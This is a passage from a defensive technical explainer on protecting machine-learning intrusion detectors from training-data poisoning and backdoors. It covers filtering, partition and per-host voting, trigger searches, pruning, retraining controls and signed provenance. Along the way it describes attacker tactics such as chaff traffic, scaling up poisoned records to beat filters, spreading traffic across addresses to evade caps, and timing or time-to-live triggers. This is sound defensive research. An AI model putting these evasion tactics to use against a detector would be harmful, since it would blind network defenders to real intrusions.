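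More importantly, the test assumes that the model already contains the backdoor, because it relies on the model's reaction to a trigger it has learned. An attacker preparing a first backdoor sends harmless traffic with a trigger the current model has not learned, so removing the trigger should barely change the model's output. The method might prevent an operator from reinforcing an old backdoor during retraining, but the results do not show that it can stop a new one.

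### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 records, of which an attacker sent 1,000. A filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned records and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the rest. These rates would be optimistic for correctly labelled backdoors.

| | Poisoned records | Innocent records |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Deleted | 900 | 9,990 |
| Remaining | 100 | 989,010 |

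The poisoning rate falls from 0.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Even the original rate was harmless to a centroid detector. The lowest rate at which Severi and colleagues reported a successful backdoor in 2023 was 0.1 per cent, ten times the new rate. But Spelter and colleagues report backdoors that work at 0.001 per cent, which would be ten records here. They edited a stored data set, so an attacker who can only send traffic may need more records.

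The number of poisoned records left after filtering may matter more than the percentage removed. In the hypothetical backdoor model, cutting the poisoned records from 1,000 to 100 raises the estimated probability of an attack only from 5 to 28 per cent, so the attack would still pass at any alert threshold above 28 per cent. To expose it, the filter would have to remove 99 per cent of the poisoned records, leaving only about ten.

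The remaining records might do less harm than this suggests, because the filter removes suspicious-looking records and leaves the most plainly benign ones, which had almost no effect on the invented model. But an attacker who knows that the filter will remove nine records in ten can send ten times as many. That requires more compromised hosts or more conspicuous traffic, so the filter still makes the attack harder.

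The filter also removes eleven innocent records for every poisoned one. Losing a random 1 per cent of records would do little harm, but filters remove the least typical ones. If monthly maintenance, a rarely used backup route and a newly opened branch office together produce 5,000 records, all of them could be among the 9,990 innocent records removed. An anomaly detector trained on the rest would raise alerts on each of these activities. A traffic classifier would lose benign examples that resemble attacks, which it needs to avoid false alarms.

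Filtering the malicious examples as well could do even more damage, because some kinds of attack are very rare. In Zaro's cleaned CIC-IDS2017 data, only 736 of about 1.7 million flows came from the botnet. A filter that wrongly removed one per cent of all flows would delete about 17,000, which could include every botnet example.

A developer can limit these losses by setting suspect records aside for checking instead of deleting them. Checking the 10,890 suspect records in the example would take an analyst about 180 hours at one minute each, or much less if the analyst judges similar records together. Cretu and colleagues suggest automating the check with a shadow server, a copy of the real server that processes suspect packets and is closely monitored to see whether they cause an attack. This could restore legitimate traffic that the filter wrongly removed. It would also approve an attacker's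 chaff, because those connections don't harm the server.

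## Limiting a source's influence and testing the trained model

Even a good filter leaves some poisoned records in the training data. A developer can limit the damage by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote, so that each record influences only one vote. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved how much poisoning this method can withstand.

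### Voting across separate parts

In partition voting, the developer runs each training record through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the record into a number, and uses that number to assign the record to one of k parts. The developer then trains one model on each part. Every model classifies each new flow, and the detector outputs the classification with the most votes.

Suppose 80 of 101 models judge a flow malicious and 21 judge it benign. At worst, the attacker reverses the vote of every model whose part contains a poisoned record. Each reversal narrows the lead of 59 by two, so the number of corrupted parts that the verdict survives is

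⌊(80 − 21)/2⌋ = 29

where the brackets mean rounding down. After 29 reversals the vote stands at 51 to 50, and one more changes the verdict. This holds whatever the poisoned records contain and however much the attacker knows. It also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool unpoisoned models, a condition that Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, spell out.

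The part a record is assigned to has to depend on that record alone. If the developer assigned records to the parts in rotation, one inserted record would shift every later record into a different part and could affect all the models.

Traffic statistics weaken the guarantee because an inserted connection often alters an existing row. This removes the old row from one part and may add the new row to another, so a single connection can corrupt two parts. A lead of 59 votes therefore protects against only 14 altered rows.

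The guarantee also covers only whether a verdict is stable, not whether it is correct. If 80 of the 101 models mistake an unfamiliar attack for benign traffic, that error is just as stable. But the developer can use the guarantee without clean data. If models trained on possibly poisoned traffic vote 80 to 21, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 30 parts to have already reversed the verdict.

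### One vote per host

If the developer splits the data by record, an attacker can easily reach 30 parts. A compromised host that adds a new record every 30 seconds would reach 30 of the 101 parts after about 35 records on average, in less than 20 minutes. After a day, it would have about 28 records in each part.

At that point the guarantee no longer applies, though the attack may still fail. In the invented backdoor model from earlier, 28 suspicious-looking records lower the estimated probability of an attack from 98 to 54 per cent, so every model would still vote "malicious". After two days, with 57 records in each part, the estimate falls to 39 per cent and all 101 models change their votes.

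The developer can instead assign all of a host's records to the same part. A compromised host can then change at most one vote, however many records it sends, so an 80–21 result becomes 79–22 at worst. The proof works the same way with hosts in place of records. To reverse the result, the attacker would need at least 30 hosts in 30 different parts, or 3 per cent of a network with 1,000 hosts.

Limiting a host's influence works only if the host cannot alter other hosts' rows in the training data. With rows like those of Severi and colleagues, a compromised laptop that contacts 30 other machines also alters those machines' rows. The developer could avoid this by computing each host's rows only from connections that the host opened, but those rows would leave out the requests that arrive at a public server. Splitting these requests by outside address offers less protection, because an attacker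 can obtain many addresses.

### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so it makes more mistakes than a model trained on all of it. Levine and Feizi measured this loss of accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). The third column gives the number of inserted or deleted training images that the vote provably withstands for at least half of the test images.

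| Data and number of parts | Training images | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 60,000 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 60,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 50,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 50,000 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 50,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |

Voting corrects many of the individual models' mistakes, but only if the task is easy enough to learn from a few examples. On the photographs, using more parts made the detector less accurate and less secure, because weak models disagree and leave the winner with a small lead in votes.

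Rare attacks pose the same problem for a traffic classifier. Zaro's cleaned data contained 736 distinct botnet flows, which would leave about seven for each of 101 models. Splitting by host could be worse, because if only one machine on the network was infected, only one model would learn to recognise that malware, and the other 100 would outvote it. The developer can give every model the same malicious examples from a trusted source, since the guarantee requires splitting only the data that an attacker might have influenced.

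Legitimate traffic cannot be divided among models as safely. If an organisation has one mail server, only one model learns what its traffic looks like, and the others may classify that traffic as malicious. Giving each host one vote limits the influence of a unique legitimate host as much as that of a compromised one.

Levine and Feizi also tested a version in which every model learns from the whole data set without its labels, but is given the labels for only one part. With 50 parts, accuracy on the photographs rose to 90.9 per cent. But this version protects only against false labels. An attacker with append access can add to the traffic that all the models learn from, and so could influence every model.

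Researchers have improved the basic method, but perhaps not by much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by assigning each record to several models in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both versions are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn as efficiently as possible from limited data, but this is a conjecture.

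Running many models also takes time. Wang and Feizi tried up to 16 models on 1.28 million images and made each network narrower to save computation. Training took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large model, but classifying 50,000 images took six to eight times as long. Classification time matters more than training time for a detector that has to keep up with live traffic.

### Tests on network traffic

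*Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2011) describes an early test of bagging to protect a detector of attacks on web applications. Biggio and colleagues called the results promising but preliminary. In bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the data. These samples may overlap, so one poisoned record can influence several votes, and the guarantee for models trained on separate parts of the data does not apply.

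More recently, *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) simulated three network segments that each trained 100 decision trees on CIC-IDS2017 flows. It pooled the trees, giving each segment its own share of the vote. When one segment reversed the labels of up to 60 per cent of its training records, the pooled trees stayed at least 99.94 per cent accurate, while the accuracy of that segment's own trees fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent.

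The result is encouraging but not surprising, since 200 unpoisoned trees will usually outvote 100 poisoned ones. Muallem and colleagues ran only one simulation, and its last figure is hard to reconcile with the attack they describe. Reversing a random 60 per cent of the labels makes most of them wrong, so the trees should have learned to give the opposite answer and scored far below 50 per cent. The attacker may have reversed only some kinds of label.

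They also suggest testing each participant's trees on shared data to identify the dishonest participant. This would reveal the crude damage in their experiment, but not a backdoor.

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, found that even a very small number of random forests voting together protected against random label flipping on tabular data. They used at most 21 forests, which an operator could easily train and run. But after hashing the records, they assigned them to training sets in turn to keep the sets equal in size. An inserted record could therefore move other records to different sets, so Levine and Feizi's proof would not apply.

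None of these experiments tests the case most relevant to append access, in which an attacker uses correctly labelled traffic from one host to plant a backdoor in a detector that gives each host one vote.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A developer who suspects that a model has already been poisoned can examine the model. Spelter and colleagues developed a way to do this after planting backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They assume an attacker with limited control over the training data, but don't state whether the poisoned records kept their correct labels. If the attacker relabelled attacks as benign, the attacker had more than append access.

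False labels would help explain why so little poisoned data was enough. In the invented backdoor model, ten real attacks with false labels would lower the estimated probability of an attack to 43 per cent, while ten harmless but suspicious-looking records would lower it only to 75 per cent.

The lowest poisoning rate that Spelter and colleagues highlight, 0.001 per cent, is ten records per million. That would be about 130 records if they trained on four fifths of the full data set of 16 million, but they concentrated on the most common attacks and give no total. The attack's reliability at this rate varied between tests. In one set of tests with brute-force attacks, which try many passwords, the success rate was 28 per cent at 0.001 per cent poisoning, 79 per cent at 0.002 per cent and 100 per cent at 0.005 per cent. Triggers based on timing generally needed less poison than those based on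 the number of packets per second.

To find the trigger, the developer takes flows that the model recognises as attacks and changes one measurement at a time. Each change adds an amount to the measurement or replaces it, either with a fixed value or with values from benign traffic. For each measurement, the developer records the smallest change that makes the model accept a large share of the attacks as benign, such as 80 per cent.

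This search alone is not enough, because clean models also react strongly to some measurements. The trigger in one backdoored model was the number of reply packets per second, which ranked only 21st when Spelter and colleagues sorted the measurements by the size of the change required.

They therefore trained a second network of the same design to imitate normal behaviour on a small set of trusted data, a technique called distillation. The second network should not learn the backdoor, since the trusted data do not contain the trigger. The developer runs the same search on both networks and gives each measurement the score

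(a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3

where a is the difference between the networks in the size of the change required, and b is the difference in the share of attacks accepted. The developer divides both by the largest difference found for any measurement, so each lies between 0 and 1.

When the trigger was the duration of the flow, that measurement scored 1.07 and the next highest scored only 0.67. The result was ambiguous when the trigger was the total time between reply packets, which scored 0.889, while the number of reply packets per second scored 0.914. Longer gaps mean fewer packets per second, which may be why the search could not separate the two measurements.

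The score also cannot show that a backdoor exists. The measurement with the largest difference in required change always has a = 1, so it scores at least 0.67 even if both networks are clean. A developer would need to compare clean models with each other to learn how high the scores usually get.

Real traffic would make the search harder. A sender who makes a flow last longer also changes its packet rate, so a trigger made of real connections affects several measurements at once. Spelter and colleagues concede that such a trigger may weaken the signal from each measurement. The botnet-like connections in Severi and colleagues' attack, which combine many measurements, would be a much harder test.

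### Removing the backdoor

Once the developer knows the trigger, one option is to clean the training data and retrain. Spelter and colleagues also tested pruning, which does not require the original data. They compared the network's internal activity with and without the trigger and switched off the artificial neurons that responded most to it. They then trained the pruned network briefly on new, clean traffic. These are the results for brute-force attacks:

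| Poisoning rate | Attack success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

Pruning nearly removed the backdoor in four of the five cases. At a rate of 0.005 per cent, about a quarter of the attacks still passed. Spelter and colleagues note that this was the lowest rate at which every attack had succeeded, but this does not explain why the backdoor survived at that rate and not at higher ones. A developer should therefore test the trigger again after pruning.

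Høyheim and colleagues remove individual connections in the network instead of whole neurons. Their method uses the fact that many neural networks contain neurons that output zero for some inputs. For any one flow, the remaining neurons form active paths from the measurements to the verdict, and the network reduces to a weighted sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ (plus a constant)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the flow's measurements, and β₁ to βₚ are weights that apply to this flow only. Each product βx shows how much one measurement contributed to the verdict. Flows with a trigger should have similar contributions, because the same measurement dominates the verdict for each flow. The developer groups flows by their contributions, compares each group with the largest one and asks an analyst to examine the measurements that differ most.

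The attacker in their experiment controlled both traffic and labels, and put a trigger in 1 per cent of the data. Half of that 1 per cent was malicious traffic relabelled as benign. The trigger was an unusual value of the packets' time-to-live, a counter that limits how many routers may forward a packet. A sender can set this value, so real traffic could carry the trigger.

Høyheim and colleagues cut the connections that a backdoor's trigger used, without retraining the network. When the trigger was in one measurement, this raised the share of malicious flows carrying the trigger that the network classified correctly from 5.19 to 90.91 per cent. When the trigger was in two measurements, the share rose from 0 to 90.48 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary malicious traffic stayed at about 91 per cent in both cases.

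Each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of flows out of 231, so the test may have included only 231 malicious flows. The trigger was also easy to find, because its time-to-live values lay outside the range in the clean data and a simple count would have exposed them. The two groups of flows were less distinct when the trigger used two measurements, and the researchers warn that the method may be less reliable against such triggers.

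Spelter and colleagues' method needs trusted traffic to train the comparison model, which a newly monitored network may not have. Høyheim and colleagues' method works with poisoned data but needs enough examples that contain the trigger, and an operator who buys a finished model may have none until the intruder uses the backdoor. The triggers tested with both methods changed only one or two measurements. Høyheim and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a harmless quirk in the training data, so an analyst has to decide which it is.

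### Controls on retraining

The operator can also make poisoning harder by controlling what each update learns and when it takes effect.

Capping the number of training records from each source limits the influence of hosts that produce unusually many. For a centroid detector, this reduces how far an attacker can move the average. It gives less protection against a backdoor, because a cap of 100 records per host still allows the 100 suspicious-looking records that hid an attack in the invented model. For a public server, the operator has to set a cap for each outside address. The easiest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's web experiment required about 840 extra requests a day, which an attacker could send from 17 addresses under a daily cap of 50 each. A cap also discards data from busy legitimate sources, such as a file server.

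Delaying the use of new traffic gives the operator time to discover an intrusion by other means, though it does not reduce the attacker's share of the training data. If the operator waits 30 days and discovers a compromised laptop after 20, it can still leave out the laptop's records. If an intruder stays hidden for longer than the delay, the poisoning is only postponed. The delay also keeps the detector at least 30 days behind legitimate changes in traffic.

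Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, combine delay with voting. They train a model on each month's data and let the latest models vote, so an attack that lasts three months can corrupt only three votes, however many records the attacker sends. In tests on news headlines with 24 monthly models, attacks lasting six to nine months provably could not change many of the classifications. The method assumes the attacker cannot falsify dates. That assumption suits network traffic because the sensor records the time.

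But the detector would not treat a new legitimate service as normal until 13 of the 24 models had been trained on its traffic, which would take more than a year. Training a model every week would shorten this to 13 weeks, but it would also let an attacker influence 13 models in the same time.

A fixed, trusted test set lets the operator compare a new model with the current one before installing it. The set should include the attacks the operator most wants to detect and should stay out of the training data. Like any accuracy test, it misses backdoors whose triggers it does not contain, and it becomes less representative as traffic drifts. The operator can add newly verified examples but should keep the old ones, so that slow declines in accuracy over many updates remain visible.

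If a test fails or an investigator finds poison, the operator can roll back to an earlier model. This requires knowing when the poisoning began. Suppose an operator retrains monthly and discovers in June that an intruder has been sending chaff since January. The May model is no safer than the June one, and the December model may raise many false alarms on June's traffic. Retraining on recent data without the intruder's records would often be better, so the operator should keep the training data and settings as well as the old models.

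Running a signature-based detector alongside the learned one gives some protection that poisoning cannot remove, because traffic does not change hand-written rules. Analysts may have signatures for many of the attacks that a backdoor would hide. A signature match on a flow that the model confidently accepts also gives the operator a reason to inspect the model. The two detectors are less independent if the developer uses the same signatures to label training data, because both could then miss an attack that matches none of them.

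### What signed data proves

Official guidance on securing AI data emphasises where the data came from. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and international partners. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends this guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

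The guidance advises organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to keep a cryptographically signed database of the data's origins (Cyber Exchange, *National Cyber Security Centre*, 2025). It also recommends digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions of the data (Intelligence Community News, *NSA releases best practices for AI data security*).

A sensor can digitally sign each record by using a secret key to calculate a number from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that number, and the check fails if someone has edited the record. These digital signatures are unrelated to the attack signatures in a detector. A signed list of all records would also reveal deletions and additions. These measures would stop an intruder from secretly changing stored records, as in Ariffin and colleagues' attack on a replay buffer. If analysts sign the labels too, nobody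 else can change those unnoticed.

Signatures do not stop an attacker with append access, because the attacker's connections really took place. The sensor observes a connection, records its size and duration correctly, and signs the record. The signature proves that this sensor produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not who controlled the machine that opened the connection, or whether that person wanted to fetch a file or to change what the detector learns. The operator has no more authoritative source for its own traffic than its own sensor, which also produces the records of the attacker's connections.

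Provenance records still help limit and repair the damage. If each record includes the sensor, the time, the host and the origin of the label, the developer can cap a host's contribution or give it a single vote. If the operator later finds that an intruder controlled a laptop from 3 March, the developer can remove the laptop's records from that date onward and retrain.
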